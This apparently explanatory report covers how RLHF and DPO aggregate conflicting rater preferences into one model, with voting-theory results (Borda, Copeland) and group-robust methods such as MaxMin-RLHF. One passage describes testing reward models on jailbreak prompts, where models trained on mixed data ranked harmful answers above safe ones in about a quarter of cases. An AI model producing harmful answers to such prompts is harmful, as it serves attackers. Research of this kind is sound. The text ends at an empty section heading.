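# Training one AI model on the preferences of many groups: methods, weaknesses and resistance to manipulation

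## What happens to disagreement when raters' choices train one model?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text in a very large collection of documents. This makes it fluent but not a dependable assistant, so they train it further on human judgements of its answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called raters (often "annotators" or "labelers" in papers) compare responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model on those choices to score each response, then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

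Comparing responses suits raters because people recognise a good answer far more easily than they can specify one in advance, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out. Most raters will prefer a program that runs to one that crashes, but they will often split over a political question or over how blunt a model should be with someone in distress. RLHF still produces a single score per response, so the fitting step has to settle the disagreement. In a simplified setting, it does this exactly as a voting rule from the eighteenth century would.

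### From comparisons to a trained policy

Training usually begins with a model that has already learned to imitate good example answers. The model generates several responses to each prompt, and raters compare them. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2022 procedure in which each rater ranked four to nine responses at a time. Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

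The next step needs an assumption about how choices relate to scores. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response y a reward r(y) and sets the chance that a rater prefers y to another response z at

P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards mean a coin toss. A gap of 1 means that y wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95%. To fit the rewards, developers minimise a loss that adds up, over all recorded comparisons, the quantity

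−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

The loss is small where the winner already has a much higher reward and large where the loser has the higher reward. Minimising it finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice, the rewards come from a neural network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response as input and can therefore score responses that no rater has compared. The rater's identity is not an input, so if two raters contradict each other, the fit treats the contradiction as randomness in one imaginary rater's choices.

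Developers then train the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule π that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability π(y). The aim is a high average reward, less a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀:

maximise (average of r(y) under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving away. (Some papers, including the survey by Halpern and colleagues, use the letter β for the inverse of this price.) If training reached the exact optimum, the result would be

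π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy thus keeps the starting model's habits and tilts them towards responses with high rewards. With a small β the tilt is steep, and a slight difference in reward moves a great deal of probability.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The derivation, which also appears in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

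r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula removes Z, because both responses answer the same prompt and Z cancels in the difference. What remains is a prediction of raters' choices in terms of the policy alone:

P(y over z) = σ(β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β log(π(z)/π₀(z))).

Developers can then adjust the policy directly to fit these probabilities to the comparisons, using the same logistic loss and no reinforcement learning. The log ratio replaces the reward and keeps the drift penalty through π₀, but the loss still pools everyone's choices as if one noisy person had made them.

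### Three meanings of pluralism

*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to do justice to people who disagree. Asked whether it is wrong to eat meat, an Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable positions (the name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable). A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective when someone asks for it, such as that of a utilitarian or a cattle farmer. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population does, so if 70% of that population says no, about 70% of the model's replies say no.

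Presenting all reasonable views requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and including too many can make weak positions seem as well supported as strong ones. A model steered to reflect a broadly defined group may stereotype it. Matching the spread of opinion in a population requires choosing the population, and the model then reproduces harmful opinions as often as people there hold them. These aims can also conflict, because a model that always lists every view does not match the spread of answers that individuals would give.

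Ordinary preference training seems to make a model's answers match the spread of opinion in a population less closely. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with people's answers, before and after such training, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions are identical. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, measured against respondents in the United States, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53. It also rose for most of the other models tested, although one comparison involving GPT-3 went the other way. These are small models from an earlier generation.

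A single policy could in principle be pluralistic in any of the three senses. This report covers methods that train one policy on conflicting preferences, not systems that train a separate model for each user or group. With one policy, a person or a formula has to determine how the preferences are combined.

### Why the fit ranks responses by Borda score

Suppose that one prompt has a fixed list of responses, every pair is compared equally often, the data are unlimited, and each response can receive any reward independently of the others. Let p(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z. The Borda score of y is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative, or the average of p(y, z) over the other responses. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who in the eighteenth century proposed the corresponding election rule, in which voters rank the candidates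 and each candidate's points for position are added up.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that in this setting a Bradley–Terry fit puts the responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores. The argument is short. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in any one reward makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. Working out that derivative gives, for every response y,

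sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of p(y, z).

The right side is the total share of contests that y won among the raters, and the left side is the total that the fitted model predicts for it. If both sums also count y against itself as half a win, each side grows by the same amount. The left side is then the same function for every response, f(t) = sum over z of σ(t − r(z)), evaluated at t = r(y). Because f always increases with t, one response has a larger reward than another exactly when it has a larger total of wins.

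The equation also shows that the fit reproduces each response's total wins but not the results of individual contests, and two very different patterns of disagreement can share the same totals. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues added an explanation of what it means for RLHF, where the contests represent the opinions of people who may want different things.

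### Sixty raters against forty

Suppose 100 raters judge three responses, comparing every pair equally often. Sixty of them rank A first, B second and C third. Forty rank B first, C second and A third. If a response gets 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40.

So B wins. Yet 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to B, and the same 60 prefer A to C. A is both the first choice of an outright majority and a Condorcet winner, meaning a response that beats each of the others head to head. Solving the equations above for this case, with A's reward set at zero, gives B a reward of about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The fitted model then predicts the following contests:

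| Contest | Raters who prefer the first response | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The totals agree for every response, as they must, but the model wrongly predicts that B beats A. Training the policy then enlarges the error. If the starting model gives the three responses equal probability and β is 1, the optimal policy produces B 51% of the time and A 38%. With β at 0.1, it produces B about 95% of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives the same example with five people and three colours, where red beats blue by 7 points to 6 although three of the five people like blue best.

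B gets a higher reward than A because of C, even though no rater ranks C first. All 100 raters place B above C, while only 60 place A above C, so B wins more comparisons overall. If C is removed, A gets the higher reward. Because the result depends on losing responses like C, adding near-duplicate responses can also change it, and the 60 raters could make A win by falsely reporting that they rank B last.

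A committee that wanted to avoid strong objections might well choose B, since every rater puts it first or second, whereas 40 put A last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda tends to favour breadth of acceptability over depth of support. Critics have long complained that the rule rewards bland options over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this to language models, suggesting that the impression that a model always gives "the safe average" may come partly from the loss function rather than from deliberate safety training. That is a plausible reading of the mathematics, but the theorem alone cannot show how much of any real model's blandness comes from the loss function.

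Even with the drift penalty, the responses whose probability grows most relative to the starting model in the exact optimum are those with the highest Borda scores. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that Borda with this penalty still fails key requirements of voting theory.

Real training also departs from the theorem in other ways. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) warn that results about elections must be reinterpreted before they are applied to RLHF. An election has a fixed slate of candidates, whereas a language model has an effectively unlimited number of possible responses, of which raters compare only a small sample. A single network must also score all prompts with shared parameters. The Borda result is best read as describing the tendency of the loss itself, before these complications add their own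 distortions.

### Majority-vote labels

The winner changes if developers first take a vote on each pair and fit the model only to the results, rather than to all 100 opinions. A against B then enters the data as a win for A, and the 40 opinions favoring B are left out.

The proof above covers this case too. Once every p(y, z) is either 1 or 0, the total on the right side is simply the number of responses that y defeats by majority. Ranking candidates by that number is the Copeland rule. In the example A has two wins, B one and C none, so A comes first. Xiao and colleagues prove that the fit then always puts a Condorcet winner on top when one exists. (Where the majorities form a clean ranking, as here, the plain loss has no finite minimum, because wider gaps between the rewards always lower it further. A small penalty on the size of the rewards fixes this and leaves the order unchanged.)

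*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) compared loss functions directly and found a similar contrast. The Bradley–Terry loss failed to recover the Copeland winner in near-ties and when majority preferences formed a cycle. A smooth loss built to imitate the Copeland rule recovered the winner whenever a stable majority existed, but was erratic near ties, as the rule itself is.

Copeland counts a 51 to 49 win the same as a 100 to 0 win, so it discards all information about how large the minority was. It can also fail to pick a winner when majorities are circular. If a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the last third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. All three responses tie under Copeland, as they do under Borda.

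It is not entirely clear how often developers use majority labels. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent systems reduce opinions to majority labels. Xiao and colleagues instead describe a practice where only one rater labels each pair because of cost. They offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well despite its poor record in voting theory. With one label per pair, every p(y, z) is 1 or 0, so the ordinary fit already follows the Copeland rule.

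That explanation is correct about the labels but less informative about the people behind them, because the "majority" on each pair is now one person. Suppose a different randomly chosen rater from the 60/40 population labels each of the three pairs. A beats both rivals with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and B beats both with probability 40%, so the majority's favourite comes first less often than B does. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once. If each has a single label from a different rater, the labels together will roughly reflect the original 60/40 split, and the fit should move back towards Borda. Developers who want the Copeland result for a population need several raters to label the same pair.

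### When disagreement is only noise

Both rules look harmless if raters share the same view and differ only through lapses of attention, but the choice between them matters when the differences are real. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition that separates the two situations. Suppose each response has an average utility across raters, and individual judgements deviate from it at random. If the deviations are independent from one response to the next and all follow the same distribution (with a mild condition that rules out odd shapes), the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by average utility, so treating disagreement as noise does not distort the ranking. Tired raters checking which of two sums is correct might come close to meeting these conditions.

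The condition fails when something about the rater makes particular responses better or worse. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects judgements but is missing from the reward model's input. Their example is a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for students with low incomes. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. The average gain is 1.2 units per user, but users prefer the response without the information in four comparisons out of five, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out. More data of the same kind would only reduce the statistical uncertainty in the fit, without correcting the error.

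A majority vote would do no better in this case, because the majority's preference causes the problem. A more sophisticated formula can't reliably identify the response with the highest social welfare, meaning average utility, because comparisons record which response a person prefers but not by how much. In the 60/40 example, suppose the 40 raters value B at 10, C at 1 and A at 0, and the 60 value A at 10 and C at 0. If the 60 value B at 9, B has the higher welfare, by 9.4 to 6. If they value B at 1, A has the higher welfare, by 6 to 4.6. Every comparison has the same result in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank responses correctly by average utility.

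The Borda count tends to give extreme utilities less weight than an average would. This hurts the low-income students but also limits the influence of a few fanatics, so whether it is a defect depends on who has the strong preferences.

Hidden context can come from the criteria raters use as well as from differences between raters. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on the mixture, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful response above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, the model trained on harmlessness alone in 3.7%, and the model trained on the mixture in 25.1%. Pooling the labels produced this trade-off between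 the two goals without anyone deciding that it was the right one.

Developers can detect such a conflict without knowing its source. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted models that give each response a range of scores instead of one, and measured how much of the variation in scores the response accounted for. In one version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture. In another version, they scored each response by the bottom of its range, so that a response disliked under either standard did badly. This cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, with accuracy on helpfulness about two points below that of the ordinary mixed model. It worked because caution was the right way to settle that conflict. It would not help the Pell Grant students, because most other users mark down the information those students find useful.

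## How can one policy be trained to serve several known groups?

Developers who record each rater's group, such as their country, age band or company department, can fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons. They must then decide how to combine the models' scores for each response, which the loss function determines in ordinary RLHF. Without such records, developers can look for groups by clustering the raters, though clustering has its own problems.

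### Three welfare formulas

Let r_g(y) be group g's reward for response y, and let U_g be the average of r_g(y) over the responses that the policy produces. Each group also has a weight w_g, often its share of the population, and the weights add up to one. Most proposals use one of three formulas:

- weighted average: maximise the sum over g of w_g · U_g
- Nash product: maximise the product over g of U_g^(w_g), which is the same as maximising the sum over g of w_g · log U_g
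- max-min: maximise the smallest U_g

In training, each usually comes with the same drift penalty as ordinary RLHF.

A single parameter, ρ, connects these three objectives. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum over g of w_g · h(U_g), where h(u) = u^ρ/ρ, or log u when ρ is 0. Setting ρ to 1 gives the weighted average, 0 gives the Nash product, and very negative values approach max-min. Lowering ρ gives more weight to gains for groups that have little.

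The formulas require different information about how the groups' utilities compare. For the weighted average, developers must know whether moving from policy A to policy B harms one group more than it benefits another, but adding 10 to all of a group's utilities does not change how the policies rank. The Nash product needs no common unit, because doubling a group's utilities multiplies the product by the same factor for every policy. However, it needs a meaningful zero for each group, such as the utility of having no model. Max-min needs both a common unit and a common zero, because it compares the groups' utility levels to find which group is worst off.

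Comparisons alone do not put different groups' rewards on a common scale. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards does not change any Bradley–Terry prediction, so the data cannot determine a zero point. The unit depends on the noise in people's choices, so a group whose raters answer consistently gets wider gaps between its rewards, and more influence on a weighted average, than a group that cares just as much but answers erratically. Developers have to supply the missing assumptions, for instance by measuring each group's reward relative to what the starting model already achieves for that group.

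### A 95% group and a 5% group

Suppose one group, with 95% of raters, values response A at 0.8 and response B at 0.6, and a second group, with the other 5%, values A at 0.65 and B at 0.9. Assume for now that the values are on a common scale and that everyone reports them honestly.

Weighted by population, A is worth 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.7925 and B is worth 0.615, so the best policy always gives A. This result doesn't depend much on the choice of unit, since B would come out ahead only if the minority's values were more than 15 times as large.

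Under max-min, a mixture of A and B is better than always giving A, which leaves the minority with 0.65, or always giving B, which leaves the majority with 0.6. If the policy gives A with probability q, the majority gets 0.6 + 0.2q and the minority gets 0.9 − 0.25q. Both groups get about 0.733 when q is two thirds, and any other mixture leaves one of them with less. Compared with always giving A, the minority gains 0.083 and the majority loses 0.067. Because the majority is 19 times as large, average welfare falls from 0.7925 to 0.733.

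The weights can matter as much as the formula:

| Rule | How often the policy gives A | Majority's utility | Minority's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, population weights | 100% | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Nash product, population weights | 100% | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Max-min | 67% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Nash product, equal weights | 30% | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Average, equal weights | 0% | 0.60 | 0.90 |

With population weights, the policy gives A every time until ρ falls below about −12, which is already strongly egalitarian, and at −20 it still gives A 88% of the time. Max-min ignores the weights. Its mixture would maximize a weighted average only if A and B scored equally, which requires a weight of 44% on the minority instead of 5%.

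Max-min is also the rule most sensitive to where each group's zero is set, which is arbitrary. Adding 0.2 to both of the majority's values would leave every predicted comparison unchanged but cut A's share under max-min from 67% to 22%. The weighted average would still favour A.

### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) brought the max-min objective to language models. It first argues against pooling preferences across groups. Suppose a group with share η of the raters prefers one response to another with probability p, and everyone else does so with probability p′. The probability in the pooled data is then η·p + (1 − η)·p′. A reward model that fits the pooled data perfectly misses the group's own probability by (1 − η)·|p − p′|, which is nearly the full difference between p and p′ when the group is small.

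From this they derive a minimum distance between the pooled reward model and the group's own, and then a minimum loss of reward for the group after training, which they call an impossibility result. The last step of the printed proof appears to omit a square, which makes the second bound larger than the argument supports, but the conclusion that small and distinctive groups lose most does not depend on that square.

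The method first fits a separate reward model for each group. It then repeatedly estimates each group's average reward under the current policy, finds the group with the lowest, and updates the policy slightly to raise that group's reward minus the drift penalty. The updates use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In the 95/5 example, the minority has the lowest average reward when the policy always gives A, so the updates make B more likely. Once A's probability drops below two thirds, the majority has the lowest average reward, and the updates make A more likely.

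The first test used the 2019 model GPT-2 to continue film reviews. The majority group (80%) preferred positive reviews, and the minority group (20%) preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long-winded text, while max-min training produced text that was positive and short. This was an easy case because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so one response could please both groups.

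The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and put the groups in direct conflict. GPT-4 supplied the ratings, following instructions such as choosing the response that an elementary school pupil could understand, or the one that only a PhD student in the field could. Chakraborty and colleagues first varied the ratio of the two groups and trained a single reward model on each mixture. At 1:1, the model ordered 66.8% of the first group's test pairs correctly and 70.4% of the second's. At 10:1, the figures were 71.6% and 42.0%, so the model did worse than chance on the minority's pairs.

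They then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's standard. The figures are win rates in per cent for the first and second group:

| Groups | Max-min | Single reward, 1:1 data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| School-level / PhD-level | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / detailed | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
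| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The large gap between the first and last columns may overstate the max-min policy's advantage, because that policy seems to have had data from equal numbers of each group. The 1:1 column is the closer comparison, and there the advantage ranges from under one point to eight. The test had only 50 prompts, so chance could easily move a win rate by several points. Beating an older model by both standards also doesn't show how well a policy handles a conflict between them, since a general improvement in quality would raise both numbers.

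### Reweighting groups during training

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied the worst-case idea to DPO. The method computes the DPO loss separately on each group's comparisons and minimises the largest of these losses. It is abbreviated GRPO, but those initials now usually refer to group relative policy optimization, an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm.

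The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, with the weights adding up to one. At every step it draws one comparison and computes its loss. It multiplies the weight of that comparison's group by the exponential of a small constant times the loss, rescales all the weights, and updates the policy in proportion to the group's new weight. Both updates include the factor N/N_g, the total number of comparisons divided by the number from that group, to make up for small groups being drawn less often. Groups with a history of high losses therefore have increasing influence on the policy. If training changes only the model's last layer, Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss of the averaged result approaches the best possible value, with an error proportional to 1/√T after T steps.

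Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Ramesh and colleagues writes the group's name into the prompt, so the policy can give A to one group and B to the other without compromise. They prove that, for a policy flexible enough to represent anything, the worst-case and ordinary objectives have the same optimum, in which every group gets its own best policy. The reweighting matters because a real network has limited capacity and data. The result is closer to what Sorensen and colleagues call a steerable model, and it offers no particular protection to a user whose group is not named in the prompt.

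"Worst-off" here means the group whose choices the policy predicts least well. A group whose raters split evenly on every pair has a loss of at least 0.69 under any policy, while a group that splits 90 to 10 can reach 0.33. The evenly split group would keep gaining weight even when further training could not lower its loss.

The main experiment avoided this problem by removing disagreement within groups. Ramesh and colleagues took survey questions answered in Nigeria (572), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as the winner and a randomly chosen alternative as the loser. They trained Gemma-2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter model, using a version of their method with a squared loss instead of a logistic loss. Across five runs, the worst group had lower loss and higher accuracy than under the same training without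 reweighting, and the five countries' losses were closer together. The test sets were small, with about 31 questions for China.

The two groups whose weights increased started with the lowest accuracy. If the group numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, these groups were Egypt and Japan, which had plenty of data, so correcting for dataset size would not have helped them.

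Synthetic tests with 300 comparisons support this distinction. When groups differed only in size, giving each group equal total weight did almost as well as the adaptive method. When one group's preferences were harder to learn, the adaptive method did clearly better in most settings. However, its squared-loss version sometimes overfitted and ended with worse rewards than ordinary training. Ramesh and colleagues say their method offers little advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn. They also suggest minimising (1 − χ) times the average loss plus χ times the worst loss, where χ runs from 0 to 1, but they leave open how to choose χ.

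The 2024 experiments showed that the training procedures could work on small models, usually with simulated raters or simplified survey data. They provide little evidence of how much a current model would gain.

### Separating what groups want from how to combine it

Both methods described so far use a fixed max-min objective. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) instead lets developers choose the objective. The paper first circulated in March 2024 under a different title, as a theory of multi-party RLHF. It assumes that every comparison is labelled with the party, or group, that made it.

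The procedure first estimates all the groups' reward functions together, assuming they are different combinations of a few shared components. It then works out a range of plausible rewards for each group, which is wider where there is less data. Finally, it chooses the policy with the highest weighted average, Nash product or minimum of the groups' rewards, using pessimistic estimates from those ranges so that the policy avoids responses that look good only because nobody has tested them. Zhong and colleagues prove bounds on how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one, given the amount of data and how well it covers the relevant responses. They also cover groups whose preferences run in cycles, which no set of rewards can represent.

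They motivate the use of separate rewards with an example of two equal groups. One group values responses A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other values them at 0, ½ and 1. In the pooled data, each pair of responses is tied, so a single reward model has no basis for ranking the three and might favour A or C by chance. With separate rewards, the Nash product and max-min both favour B, which gives each group ½.

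That conclusion holds if the policy must settle on one response. If it may randomise, choosing A or C with equal probability also gives each group ½ on average, and neither formula ranks B above this. The formulas measure average utility, so they do not distinguish between compromising in every answer and favouring one group in some answers and the other in the rest. The same applies to the two-thirds mixture in the 95/5 example, where no user receives a response that is two-thirds A.

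When developers apply the formula also matters. One approach in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) learns individual reward models and merges them into a single reward using a rule from social choice theory, with guarantees about how much data this takes. Training then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF.

With a weighted average, merging rewards first gives the same result as computing utilities first, but with max-min it does not. In the 95/5 example, taking the lower of the two groups' rewards for each response scores A at 0.65 and B at 0.6. A policy that maximises this merged reward always gives A, which leaves the minority with 0.65. Applying max-min to the groups' average utilities instead produces the mixture, which gives each group 0.733. Merging first protects people from individual answers they strongly dislike, but it cannot offset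 a group's low reward on one answer with a high reward on another.

The same work describes a second approach, in which raters state probabilities for their preferences and the method combines those probabilities without first fitting individual rewards.

### When the worst-off group supplies little data

Max-min training relies most heavily on the reward model of the worst-off group, which may have supplied the fewest comparisons. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the GPT-2 film-review test with minorities of different sizes. The minority had to make up roughly 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. With smaller shares, the policy served the minority much worse than a policy trained on the minority's true rewards. The original test, in which max-min training worked well, had a minority of 20%.

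When each group has its own reward model, the bound on a group's estimation error includes a term that shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. If 10,000 comparisons are split 95 to 5 between two groups, the minority supplies 500, and its term is about 4.4 times as large as the majority's.

Under max-min, such errors change the policy. Suppose the reward model estimates the 5% group's value for A at 0.75 when it is really 0.65. Max-min then gives A 86% of the time instead of 67%, and the minority gets 0.69 instead of 0.73. If the estimate is 0.55 instead, A's share falls to 55% and the majority gets 0.71. A population-weighted average would always give A despite either error. Max-min is meant to protect the minority, but it depends more on accurate data about that group than the weighted average does.

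Mukherjee and colleagues address this by learning from what the groups have in common. In a simple reward model, a list of numbers θ_g records how much group g values each feature of a response. MaxMin-RLHF fits each θ_g from that group's data alone. SharedRep-RLHF writes it as θ_g = B · m_g, where the columns of the matrix B represent a few traits that raters may care about, and m_g lists the weight group g gives each trait. Comparisons from all groups help to estimate B, so the minority's 500 comparisons are needed mainly to estimate the few weights in m_g. In a neural network, this means adding a shared layer followed by one output unit per group.

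The change raised the win rate over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20% on sentiment control, mathematical reasoning and single-turn dialogue, and the advantage was clearest when the minority was small. The change should help least when a minority wants a trait that nobody else cares about, because the model can then learn about that trait only from the minority's own comparisons. The mixing weights also cannot be negative, so a group that dislikes what others like needs a separate column of B for that dislike.

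Developers could also collect more labels from the groups they understand least. Ding and colleagues adapt their welfare formula to do this, replacing groups with individuals and utility with the accuracy of each person's training labels. A model labels most comparisons, and the limited budget for human labels is spent one comparison at a time on whichever is expected to raise welfare most. They prove that maximising average accuracy can leave a group badly represented even when the budget is large enough to meet every group's needs. In tests with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, they used true labels for 20% of comparisons, giving priority to a chosen group and to people whom the model predicted poorly. This closed 75% to 86% of the average gap in predictive performance between training on model labels alone and training on true labels alone. The true labels came from synthetic datasets,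 so the result doesn't show what human raters would contribute.

### Changing the rule after training

Training builds the developers' chosen aggregation formula into the policy. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, argues that aggregation should be explicit and adjustable, so that people can inspect it, argue about it and change it. She is partly concerned that a model that permanently combines today's preferences will drift away from the society using it, and that developers may put off retraining because it is expensive.

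Her pipeline learns a few reward functions that all raters share and describes each rater by a short list of weights on those functions. Unlike the mixing weights in SharedRep-RLHF, these weights can be negative in her experiments. When a user asks a question, the language model writes several candidate answers, a "jury" of individual reward models ranks them, and a voting rule selects the one the user sees. The jury or the voting rule can change without retraining the language model. When values shift, new participants compare a small selection of the original responses, and the system fits only their weights.

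The evidence so far is a proof of concept. Freedman simulated raters from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries by assuming how much people in each period valued things like equality, authority and purity. The jury's make-up and the voting rule both substantially affected which answers won. That supports her claim that these choices deserve scrutiny, but it doesn't show which jury or rule is right. A jury can also choose only among the answers the model writes, so no voting rule can select a minority's preferred answer if the model never produces it.

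Adjusting a trained policy is harder, especially under the Nash product or max-min. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh note that such non-linear formulas normally require retraining whenever their parameters change. One of their methods breaks the problem into a series of weighted averages, which are easier to solve, and a nearly training-free version combines policies already trained for single objectives. They also propose preparing a small portfolio of policies so that, for any formula in a wide range, at least one policy is close to the best. For the 95/5 groups, a portfolio might hold one policy that always gives A and another that gives A two thirds of the time. Whoever deploys the model could see what each group would get under each policy before choosing.

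## What if the groups are unknown, or the raters are simulated?

The methods in the previous section require data on which group made each comparison, which many datasets don't record. Demographic traits are a poor substitute because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, as Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). Developers can infer the groups from the choices themselves only if the data show which choices came from the same person. More anonymous comparisons don't make up for this missing information.

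### Why pooled comparisons cannot reveal the groups

Suppose two populations rank the same three responses:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | half A, B, C; half C, B, A | half B, A, C; half C, A, B |
| Result for every pair | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| First choices | half A, half C | half B, half C |
| Raters who prefer A to B, asked about B and C | all choose B | all choose C |

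Pooled comparisons show all three pairs tied in both populations, however many raters take part. But B is everyone's second choice in population 1, while in population 2 half the raters rank it first and half rank it last. If everyone values a first choice at 1, a second at 0.6 and a third at 0, the max-min policy for population 1 always gives B, and everyone gets 0.6. In population 2, the same policy would give half the raters 1 and the other half 0. Max-min would choose A there, but no method can use the pooled data to distinguish the two populations.

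The last row of the table shows that one more question is enough to tell the populations apart if the data link two choices by the same rater.

A position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, argues that this problem affects RLHF generally when groups conflict, whatever the sample size. In its simulation, two groups had opposing preferences over five attributes. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to both groups together had weights near zero, so it scored responses almost equally. Its mean squared error was 0.008 on the pooled probabilities but 0.06 to 0.07 on each group's own. In a second test, the ratio between the two errors rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups' preferences moved further apart.

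These figures show how a good overall fit can hide bad predictions for each group, although directly opposed groups are an extreme case. The paper recommends that researchers disclose the make-up of their groups, their uncertainty about preferences within each group, the size of the identification gap, and how much their results depend on the assumed mixture of groups.

A persistent 50/50 split can come from two opposing camps, from raters choosing at random, or from raters who have no preference but must pick an answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous two-way choices reveal the overall direction of preference but cannot separate these explanations. Asking the same rater twice measures stable disagreement, because members of firm camps repeat their answers, while random answers are unrelated. Letting raters abstain measures how many have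 no preference. The paper tests its estimators only on synthetic data.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) found few preference datasets in which several identifiable people judge the same items. PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 provides combined scores without rater identities. A dataset may therefore work for one of the methods below but not for another.

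### Clustering raters by their choices

MaxMin-RLHF can find groups if each rater has made several comparisons and the data show which comparisons came from the same rater. Developers choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each. A form of expectation-maximization assigns each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's whole set of choices most probable, and refits each reward model to the comparisons from its assigned raters. It repeats these two steps until the results settle. Max-min training then uses the reward models to produce one policy.

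Without a record of which comparisons came from the same rater, the algorithm would have to treat each one as coming from a different rater. Two opposite reward models could then fit any dataset, because one of them would predict whichever response was chosen. Having several comparisons per rater makes it meaningful to assign raters to groups. Suppose members of one group choose a certain kind of response 70% of the time and members of the other 30%. If the groups are the same size and the reward models are known, the algorithm would place a rater in the correct group 70% of the time with one comparison, 84% with five and 95% with fifteen.

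Chakraborty and colleagues tested the algorithm on three pairs of groups, with 30 simulated raters from each group. For every pair, it placed all 60 raters correctly after the fourth iteration. The task was easy, since GPT-4 simulated every rater by following one of two opposite instructions, and the algorithm was set to look for two groups.

Real raters may not divide so neatly. Someone might agree with one group on politics and another on tone, but the algorithm has to put that person in a single group. It also returns as many groups as developers request, whether or not raters actually divide that way. A sensible check is whether the groups predict raters' choices on new prompts better than a single reward model does.

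### Predicting a spread of scores

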